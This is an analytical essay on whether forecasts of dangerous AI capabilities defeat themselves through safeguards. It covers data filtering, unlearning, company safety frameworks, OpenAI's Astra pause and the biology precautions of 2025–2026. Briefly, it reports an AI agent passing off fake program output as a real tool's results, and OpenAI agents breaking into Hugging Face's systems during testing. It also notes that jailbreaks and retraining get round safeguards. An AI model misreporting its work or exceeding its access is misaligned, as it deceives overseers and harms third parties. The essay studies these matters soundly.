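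The unintended damage from filtering is mostly to neighbouring subjects. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, token filtering made the model slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at subjects further from medicine. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also used medicine as a stand-in, measured how much worse filtered models became at predicting correct answers to exam questions. At about 1 billion parameters, the decline in biology was roughly a third of the decline in medicine. A company that sells its models to drug makers might not accept that decline and might prefer a classifier it can switch off for trusted customers.

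The lost capability can also come back if somebody trains the model further. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as the safeguards that developers add after training could withstand. However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that such a run would cost less than $100 if a suitable set of documents exists. O'Brien and colleagues think the documents are the real obstacle, since the public test and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make.

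Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only about 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, and for some others the filter made almost no difference. Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability, and cost about $80 in computing for the largest model.

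Other groups report very different amounts of retraining. A model that Shilov and colleagues trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles needed 85 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered one, while Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text. The models differ in size, subject and training data, so the totals are a poor guide to how long a filter would last in a commercial model. Comparisons within one experiment are more useful. In addition to filtering, Glarou and Jaggi pushed the model, at intervals during its original training, to get worse at some of the removed medical text. Catching up then took about 20 times as much retraining as with filtering alone, which is a large improvement but still only about two million tokens.

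Retraining isn't always necessary. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says online search can also supply what the training data left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search without the model, so the model may add little. That is fair when the difficulty is finding a fact, but less convincing when a novice has the paper and can't follow it, because a filtered model may still be good at explaining papers.

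A forecast about underlying capability should therefore state whether the model may use documents and search tools. If it may, filtering is much less likely to make the forecast false.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Unlearning also aims at the capability itself. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates two goals that are often both called unlearning. Untraining cancels the influence of particular examples, so that the model resembles one that never saw them. Unlearning, in the narrower sense, removes a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned from other examples. Only unlearning in this sense would make a forecast about a dangerous capability false, because a model untrained on a hundred virology papers could still have learned the same techniques from other sources.

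Recent research suggests that current unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that a language model's answers can reveal almost nothing about a subject while its hidden representations, the intermediate numbers it computes, still carry the information. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found this pattern in models that sort inputs into categories. Unlearning had mainly changed the last step, where the model picks a category, and left earlier layers much as they were. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed how knowledge can persist after unlearning in very small networks, whose contents researchers can read directly from the weights. These sorting models and tiny networks are not much like a commercial chatbot, but the results agree with what happens when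 researchers retrain language models.

In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, for example, a model that had unlearned biology caught up after 13 million tokens, while the filtered model took 85 million. The gap can be smaller. Rathi and Radford's largest model needed only 1.5 times as much retraining after the cruder filtering of whole documents as after unlearning, though it needed 13 times as much after token filtering.

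Hidden knowledge makes it harder to say what counts as underlying capability. Suppose a model has been trained to unlearn virology and no longer answers questions about it, however they are asked, but brief retraining restores the knowledge. It seems reasonable to say that the capability is gone if users can reach the model only through the company's website, where they can't retrain it, but it plainly remains if the weights are public, because users can then retrain the model themselves. A forecaster can deal with this by stating what testers may do to the model, such as whether they may retrain it and for how long.

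Roland and colleagues route what a model learns about virology, cybersecurity and other sensitive subjects into separate modules, which a developer can switch off. With a module off, the model performs about as well as one trained on filtered data, and it is harder to retrain in the subject than a model that has unlearned it. A company could give a virology laboratory the full model and everyone else the reduced one. A forecast about "the next model" would then have to specify the version, because the two would have different underlying capabilities.

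### Which pairings can produce self-defeat

A pause mainly delays a model. If a company stops work for six months, a model due in June arrives in December, probably with the same capability or a greater one. A forecast that the company will have such a model by 30 June is then false, and it is self-defeating if it caused the pause. The pause does not falsify an undated forecast about "the next model", and it may not falsify a dated forecast that covers all developers, since a competitor could build such a model by that date.

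Set against the four targets, the safeguards compare as follows.

| Safeguard | Underlying capability | Deployed behaviour | Announcement | Harm in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Little change | Less help, though some users get round it | No change if the threshold is an ability | Possibly less |
| Classifiers | No change | Much less help for most users | No change if the threshold is an ability | Possibly less |
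| Access limits | No change | No help for people without access | No change if the threshold is an ability | Possibly less |
| Data filtering | Lower in the filtered subject, until someone retrains the model or supplies the information | Less help, unless the user or a search tool supplies the information | Less likely if tests show that the ability is missing | Possibly less |
| Unlearning | Hidden more than removed | Less help | Less likely if tests miss what is hidden | Possibly less |
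| Pause | Later | Later | Usually later | Later, unless another model serves as well |

The clearest cases of self-defeating forecasts are predictions of how a deployed model will behave that lead a company to add classifiers or limit access. These safeguards can greatly reduce the help a novice gets from the model. Because they leave the capability in place, testers can remove them and check whether the forecast would have been true.

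Data filtering can make a forecast of underlying capability defeat itself, but only under narrower conditions. The warning has to arrive before the company trains the model. This is possible, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that some organisations use risk forecasts to plan when safeguards must be ready. The capability also has to depend on knowledge that a filter can find, and the forecast must not already account for documents or retraining that would restore it. Even then, the self-defeat would be hard to prove, because few companies would pay to train an unfiltered version of their best model for comparison. In mid-2025, developers were also relying more on protections around a finished model than on removing its capabilities, and those protections can't make such a forecast false.

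Any of these safeguards could reduce harm, so a forecast of harm can defeat itself in the sense that its probability becomes too high. The outcome will hardly ever reveal this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median estimates imply about a 99% chance of a year without a major epidemic, with or without safeguards. The safeguards in that scenario also included a requirement that companies keep the weights of the most advanced models private. No single company can achieve this, because if it protects its model and a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable one, an attacker can use the rival's.

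Forecasts of announcements are the least likely of the four to defeat themselves. When a framework defines its threshold as an ability, adding a classifier gives the developer no reason to withdraw its finding that the model has that ability. A warning may even make an announcement more likely, if it persuades a cautious developer to declare that it can't rule the capability out.

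## How company safety frameworks turn a forecast into a safeguard

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability has to decide whether to act before it knows for certain. Companies write threshold frameworks partly to make that decision in advance, but applying the frameworks still requires a lot of forecasting.

Staff usually start with evidence, such as test results, and use it to estimate what the model or its successor can do. The framework's trigger rule determines whether that estimate is enough to require safeguards. If it is, staff build them, and executives then decide whether to release the model.

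Only the evidence in a company safety framework is mostly measurement. A test shows what a model did with one set of tools and instructions, so any statement about what a skilled attacker could get from it next year is a forecast. The decision to release the model depends on another forecast, that the safeguards will keep the harm small.

### The wording of the triggers

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, required the company to show that a new model was sufficiently far below a threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. This required a forecast, because staff had to allow for how much the model might improve before the next round of tests. Under this rule, uncertainty alone could trigger safeguards, as it did for biology in 2025.

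Version 3.4 has a different kind of rule for AI research. Anthropic can meet this threshold with models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also meet it through "dramatic acceleration", which requires the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities progressing at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

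Doubling is a higher bar than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, normal progress combines three times the computing power with algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be

$$9 \times 9 = 81,$$

because one year has to bring two years' progress.

The rule lets Anthropic count progress that hasn't happened yet. Even the comparison requires some guesswork, because AI already helps with the research and nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without it.

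OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its High capability level, and also during development for models at its Critical level. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. This definition refers to what a model can do, not what it is expected to do. But a developer that must protect a model during training can't wait for tests of the finished model, so in practice it has to act on partial evidence.

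Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, relies on early-warning tests that a model should pass some time before it reaches a dangerous level of capability. The first version aimed to test models again after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning. The trigger is a measurement, but whoever sets the pass mark has to forecast how far a model could advance between tests.

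The differences matter most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose staff see a 20% chance that their current model is over a threshold and a 60% chance that the next one will be. Anthropic's 2024 rule would require safeguards now, since nobody could show that the current model is far below the threshold. A rule with the "observe or expect" wording would probably require them too, because of the next model. A rule that required proof of the ability would not require safeguards yet. Under Google DeepMind's approach, whether safeguards were required would depend on the pass mark.

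### The Astra pause

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, during a test of their hacking skills. By early August, OpenAI had a few days of test results on Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from these results and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and announced this the next day.

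OpenAI was therefore acting on a forecast of what fuller testing might show, not on a finding that Astra met the threshold. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever it ran as an agent, including in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

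OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the company's latest models. The largest run it had planned was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of the new precautions, added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

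Judging by the dates, the Astra forecast probably did not cause the two-week pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the full two weeks were over by then, the pause began no later than 4 August, three days before the announcement about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to make the training systems more secure. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and the 18 August post cites both the incident and the evidence on Astra.

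Most likely, the break-in set off the pause and the judgement about Astra led to further controls. At least one safeguard clearly followed from that judgement. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, even outside training and testing. But OpenAI was responding to its own conclusion, and there is no sign that publishing the conclusion made it do anything it would not have done anyway.

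On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when a hardened browser opened a file.

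The forecast of 7 August came true despite the safeguards. Most of them changed what users could get from Astra or what it could reach, but left its hacking ability in place. The hold on the largest run could have delayed a capability, but that run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

A forecast about ordinary users of Astra would have been much more likely to be self-defeating. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Sol refused 59% of forbidden requests for help with hacking and Astra refused 91.5%. Separate classifiers could catch some of the requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also planned to limit advanced security work to a small group of testers at first. It based the release on its forecast that these measures would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

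### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's case depends much more heavily on a forecast. In the autumn of 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that by 2 November Anthropic thought it might be about to meet the AI research threshold, based on internal estimates and its expectations of future models. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had written more than 90% of the code contributed in September.

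Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new passage, in which Anthropic says it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not based this on what it had observed from current models. The forecasting company FutureSearch describes the passage in the same way and adds that it names no model. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two judgements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

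Based on measurements alone, the decision would have been very close. In an August report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought it probably had not. A company might not want to wait for a clearer result because, as Zinner explains, the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it, so safeguards that depend on the benchmark may come too late.

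But outsiders can't check the forecast or give it a Brier score, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or by when. Its redactions also kept METR from describing the company's forecasts for future models.

The "observe or expect" wording also lets a company announce that it has met the threshold before the event happens. Anthropic met its threshold by expecting the pace of progress to double, and it will still have met it in November if the doubling never comes. But the forecast could turn out false, possibly because of the company's own precautions.

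On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing a slowdown. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on building stronger ones during the first 14 days after training it.

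A delay of this length could matter. Suppose progress is running at exactly twice the normal pace and then stops completely for six weeks. Over the whole year it would come to

$$2 \times \frac{52 - 6}{52} \approx 1.77$$

normal years' worth, which is short of the doubling. The real loss would be smaller, since Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. But with an estimate as close to the line as 1.97, even a small loss could decide whether the doubling happens.

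Whether this would count as self-defeat depends on why Anthropic slowed down. Amodei said the reasons were to better protect the model weights from theft and to better control the model's behaviour, and The Geek reports that no particular incident or flaw prompted the decision. Amodei had already called for an industry slowdown in September, before any of the filings. Concern about AI speeding up its own development could have led to both the determination and the delay, without the determination causing the delay.

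### Whose forecasts count

In both cases the company's own forecast was the one that mattered, and the rules make this hard to avoid. Anthropic will treat its research threshold as met "if we determine" that the conditions hold, and OpenAI decided for itself that Astra might be Critical. An outsider cannot trigger the safeguards directly and has to persuade someone who can.

METR is the best candidate for an outsider whose published forecast prompted Anthropic to act. HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos* states that Anthropic acted immediately after METR published its assessment. METR published on 5 November, five days before the filing. But Anthropic had written on 2 November that it might meet the threshold imminently, so publication can at most have prompted a step Anthropic was already close to taking. METR's reviewers may have influenced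 Anthropic earlier through private comments, but that outside influence would not be the effect of a published forecast. METR was also mostly judging how much acceleration had already happened, using Anthropic's data, so its assessment was closer to a second reading of that data than to a forecast.

The evidence for influence in the other direction is better. FutureSearch gives a 78% chance that Anthropic will formally declare that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds, or adopt equivalent safeguards, by 21 May 2027. It treats the November filing as a strong sign of this. HeadTopics reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that campaigns on AI safety and publishes forecasts, called the acceleration in METR's report very unexpected.

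There is no clear public case of an outside forecast changing a trigger. Outsiders may have had more effect earlier, when companies were deciding which thresholds to write, and private discussions leave few traces. Still, when an outside expert's warning doesn't come true, the existence of a threshold framework isn't enough to show that the company heeded it.

### How version 3 loosened Anthropic's commitments

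Anthropic once promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Until version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026, its policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the second list unilaterally.

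Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. This is a serious argument, but every other developer can make it too, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic tries to deal with this by promising to do more when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

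The AI research threshold shows how much the change matters. There, Anthropic plans ambitious research on security, detailed logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. None of these plans requires it to slow down. The industry list is much more demanding. It calls for a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and that insiders, including the chief executive, could not misuse them.

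Some of the plans probably didn't depend on the November determination. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic was already aiming, in a separate roadmap, for comprehensive monitoring by 1 January 2027. Anthropic describes its roadmap targets as public goals that it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments.

The policy imposes some duties on Anthropic when it goes ahead despite high risk. If its case for continuing relies heavily on the danger that competitors already pose, the risk report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect most of the board. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted report that covers a model over the AI research threshold. The review requirement depends on a finding about a model, but the November determination was about the company's rate of progress.

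A weaker commitment makes self-defeat less likely. Take the earlier example of a model with a risk of 0.6 without safeguards and 0.1 with them. When the chance of safeguards equalled the published forecast, publishing 0.6 brought the true risk down to 0.3. If the company is only half as likely to act on any given forecast, the response function becomes

$$f(p) = 0.6 - 0.25p,$$

and the same forecast leaves the risk at 0.45. The forecaster looks more accurate, but only because the company did less about the danger.

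This loosening affects some forecasts much more than others. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its protections against non-novel biological weapons, and it expects to keep meeting the industry standard. A warning that users will get dangerous help with biology can therefore still lead to safeguards that make it false. But the obvious way to keep a warning about the speed of AI research from coming true is to slow down, which Anthropic no longer promises to do.

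Anthropic may slow down even when its commitments don't require it to. Its policy says it would strongly consider a pause in cases those commitments don't cover, and in November it announced a delay that its plans for the AI research threshold did not require. Forecasters who want to allow for a company's reaction therefore have to judge what its executives are likely to choose, with only a few past decisions to go on.

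## The biological-risk precautions of 2025 and 2026

Most of those past decisions concern biology. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly released models under protections meant for dangerous ones, without having found that the models were dangerous. Each company had predicted that its models would soon become dangerous. These cases are therefore a good place to look for self-defeating forecasts, but none of the forecasts clearly defeated itself, and most were never firmly confirmed or refuted.

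### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, it judged the model far enough below its biology threshold to need only ordinary protections, but warned that later models might soon reach that threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next and most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before its policy required them, and it expected to need practice at running them.

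Anthropic released the next model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Most of its tests of the model were "rule-out" tests. A low score on such a test shows that a model is below the threshold, but a high score does not show that it is above. Showing that a model is above the threshold takes a "rule-in" test, which is much harder to run and usually means a trial with human participants.

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4's result |
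|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (average score with the model divided by average score without it) | Acceptable risk up to 2.8; significant extra risk from 5 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules the threshold out; over 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Under 50% rules the threshold out; over 80% rules it in | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the experts |
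| Questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that would assemble into a virus and get past sellers' screening | Success with at least one pathogen | No success |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%. People who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, though all of them made critical mistakes.

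By Anthropic's own criterion, a ratio of 2.53 was acceptable. But with groups this small, it was too close to 2.8 to be reassuring. If the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been

$$\frac{63}{22.5} = 2.8.$$

Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

The other results were mixed. On one virology task, Opus 4 scored above the level meant to show that it had reached the threshold. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. The image questions were no longer informative because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model for three days and reported substantially more risk at some stages of obtaining a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many people. It is hard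 to tell from these results whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and Anthropic didn't claim to know.

Anthropic put real-time classifiers on Opus 4, which at first targeted only biological weapons. Slower monitoring checked for breaches afterwards, outsiders could earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and contractors searched public forums and black markets for new ones. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data could leave the computers that stored the weights. It said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In a later account, Anthropic still called the decision precautionary.

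The warning published with Sonnet 3.7 was not self-defeating. It concerned what later models could do, and classifiers do not change a model's underlying capabilities. There is also no sign that publishing the warning mattered. Anthropic acted on its own view of where its models were heading, and would presumably have done the same if it had kept that view private. It is unknown whether the warning was right about Opus 4 in particular.

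The timing also makes the safeguards a poor guide to how dangerous Opus 4 was. In the model's system card, Anthropic gives the inconclusive tests as the reason for the protections, but it had already decided to protect its next top model soon after launching Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 4 came out alongside Opus 4 with only ordinary protections, and its ratio in the planning trial was just 1.70. This is weak evidence that the test results determined which model was protected, because the earlier decision covered only the most advanced model. Sonnet 4 might have gone without the classifiers even with a somewhat worse score.

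### Epoch AI's assessment of the tests

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025), Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. Question sets that a computer can mark made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had rapidly caught up with human experts on most of the public question sets. Ho and Berg thought a low score on such a test was good evidence of safety but a high score was ambiguous, because the questions leave out much of the real work.

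Ho and Berg could say much less about the unpublished tests. In the planning trial, Anthropic's threshold for significant extra risk was five times the score of the internet-only group. That group scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. If the scale stopped at 100%, no model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous it was. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether the scale stopped there.

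The tests also barely addressed two of the sceptics' main objections. Making a virus takes manual skill learned by doing and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Ho and Berg thought sceptics might be overestimating the importance of manual skill, since virologists did not single it out as the main obstacle, but they agreed that only physical trials could resolve this objection.

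They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make a biological weapon, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its protections. Both conclusions can be right, because it takes much less evidence to justify a precaution than to establish a finding. A one in five chance that a model could help somebody start a pandemic would be enough to justify a filter, but not to record a forecast of that capability as true.

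### OpenAI's forecast of June 2025

OpenAI's forecast that upcoming models would reach High capability in biology came out on 18 June, five days after Ho and Berg published. OpenAI rates a model High if it could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level. The forecast gave no deadline or probability, so it could hardly turn out false, because a later model might still reach High capability.

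The post also described OpenAI's safeguards. The company was training its models to give the general public broad explanations of biology while withholding detailed steps and laboratory troubleshooting. Monitors covered every product that used its most capable models and blocked suspicious answers. Some cases went to human reviewers, who could suspend accounts. To look for gaps, the company paired people skilled at breaking safeguards with biologists who could judge whether the resulting answers were dangerous.

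Early versions of this plan were already running on o3, which OpenAI rated below High, when the forecast appeared, so the forecast cannot have caused them. It may have had some effect on later additions, since releasing an unprotected High model after the announcement would have embarrassed OpenAI. But the company had been testing its models' biology skills during training, and the results could have led to both the forecast and the safeguards, as in the example of the managers who ordered a filter before the biologist published. This explanation is much more likely because the forecast and the safeguards were announced in the same post.

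The safeguards could not have made the forecast false because, as Axios noted, it described what OpenAI's models would be able to do without mitigations. They could have falsified a prediction about how much help novices would get from the released models, though Heidecke told Axios that 99% performance in catching harmful use would not be enough and that OpenAI needed near perfection.

### ChatGPT Agent

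Twenty-nine days later, on 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company treated the product as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the associated safeguards, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

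The test results were close to those of earlier models. A version without refusal training did no better than its predecessors on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, where even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40%. It got the best score of any OpenAI model on fixing faulty laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert's 42%. It and the other models in the comparison scored above the 80th percentile of PhD experts on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how.

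SecureBio found a bigger difference on ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the literature. The agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. After failing to install a biological design tool, the agent also wrote substitute programs and passed off their output as the real tool's results.

OpenAI also had seven outside experts try the model for three to five hours each. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience and judgement, but that an inexperienced user would still lack practical skills. The model also made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. OpenAI's threshold is about novices, so these comments, if anything, suggest that the model had not reached it. The experts did worry about a determined novice with resources.

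OpenAI acted because its previous models had already been on the cusp of High. Each improvement looked minor, but enough of them together could carry a model over the threshold. This is a sensible way to deal with gradual progress, but it means that no test result marks the point where OpenAI's models became High. On tasks that did not benefit from searching many sources, SecureBio found the agent roughly level with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High a month earlier. Part of what changed between June and July was how much doubt OpenAI would accept.

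Whether the June forecast came true depends on what it was about. If it was about what OpenAI would announce, it came true within a month, provided that "treated as High" counts. If it was about the models' actual ability, nobody knows whether it came true then. ChatGPT Agent may have had High capability, or a later model may have been the first to reach it.

### The models of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic used the label CB-1 for the ability to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 for a higher threshold concerning novel ones. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities. It judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic said it would also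 treat Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

More than a year after Opus 4, the company was still applying protections without declaring that a model had the ability they were meant to guard against. The doubt about known weapons had not changed, and a similar doubt was growing about novel ones.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, explains why that is difficult to resolve. Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2. It based most of its case on sessions in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model and found weaknesses in its strategic judgement, its ideas or the calibration of its technical advice. The results of such sessions depend on who takes part, and the sessions are hard to repeat for every new model.

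The strongest safeguard of the period was on Claude Fable 5, a general-access model of the same class as Mythos. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could offer it to people in other fields. If an expert had published a forecast that novices would get dangerous biology help from Fable 5, the block would have done about as much as any safeguard can to prevent that outcome. Without the block, the forecast might well have been true, given what Anthropic thought about Mythos 5.

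Fable 5 is the best candidate for self-defeat among these cases, but it's hard to name a published forecast that caused the block. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which warned that advances in biotechnology could lead to novel biological threats and that several states probably have active weapons programmes. But this was mainly evidence about who might want to misuse a model. Anthropic's own tests showed what the model could do, and they were probably reason enough for the block.

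### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic said its biology tests could not establish whether the risk was low or high, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". It had originally planned for the thresholds to help build agreement. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would protect the model and show its evidence to governments and other companies, which might then act too. Instead, it protected its models without being sure they had crossed a threshold, and found that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

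A company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has little to gain from finding out once its safeguards are on. Before then, a clear test result decides whether the company needs them. Afterwards, proof that the model is dangerous changes nothing for that model. Proof that it is safe would let the company remove the classifiers, which use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, but the next model will probably need them anyway. Trials with people are slow and expensive, so it is understandable that a company would spend the money on the next model instead.

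So precaution probably leaves capability forecasts unresolved more often than it makes them false. Adding classifiers cannot make such a forecast false, but companies that add them early have much less reason to find out whether it was true.

Anthropic reached clear negative conclusions about models well below a threshold. It found that Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger protections, and that Opus 4 was far from the next threshold up. A forecast that one of these models would cross the threshold in question could therefore be marked wrong. For models near or above a threshold, Anthropic said it could not rule out that they had crossed it, rather than concluding that they had. Scoring experts' forecasts only when a company reaches a firm conclusion would penalize their false alarms but leave out many of their correct warnings.

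Precaution can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI also took precautions in cybersecurity when it could not rule out critical capability in Astra, yet it reached a firm answer in 25 days. Testers could try Astra's attacks on real software and see whether they worked. In biology, no responsible tester can ask a novice to make a real pathogen, so biologists have to use harmless substitutes and argue about how much these prove. Anthropic did keep looking for better evidence, and supported the long laboratory trial with novices.

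The other reason is that Astra's results were much more extreme. It is hard to dispute the capabilities of a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in a browser. If a future model helped most novices complete an entire harmless laboratory task that hardly any could complete with the internet alone, a company might well declare the biology threshold crossed, whatever precautions it had already taken.

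### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its next full account of these risks on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. It rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, but stressed substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, according to a summary by the brokerage Webull. These ratings are forecasts of harm with the safeguards on. The risk can be low even if an unprotected Mythos 5 could be very useful to an attacker, as long as attackers are rare and the safeguards mostly work.

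A rating of this kind already accounts for the company's response, so it is more like a fixed point than a warning that nobody has acted on yet. It would defeat itself only if calling the risk low made people careless.

The reasoning about novel weapons includes some actual numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, gives Anthropic's ranges as a 1–10% chance that any one potential attacker tries to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds in making something much worse than Covid-19, and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody then uses it or lets it escape. The top of each range gives

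$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.002$$

for each attacker, and the bottom gives 0.000005. Anthropic's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what these figures imply if there are ten potential attackers.

The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. Mowshowitz thinks even the highest is too low, partly because states have pursued such weapons and had accidents with them, and partly because the chance of success ought to depend on how much AI helps. Waiting a decade is unlikely to settle this disagreement, because even with a risk of 1 in 50, there is a 98% chance that no such catastrophe will happen in that time.

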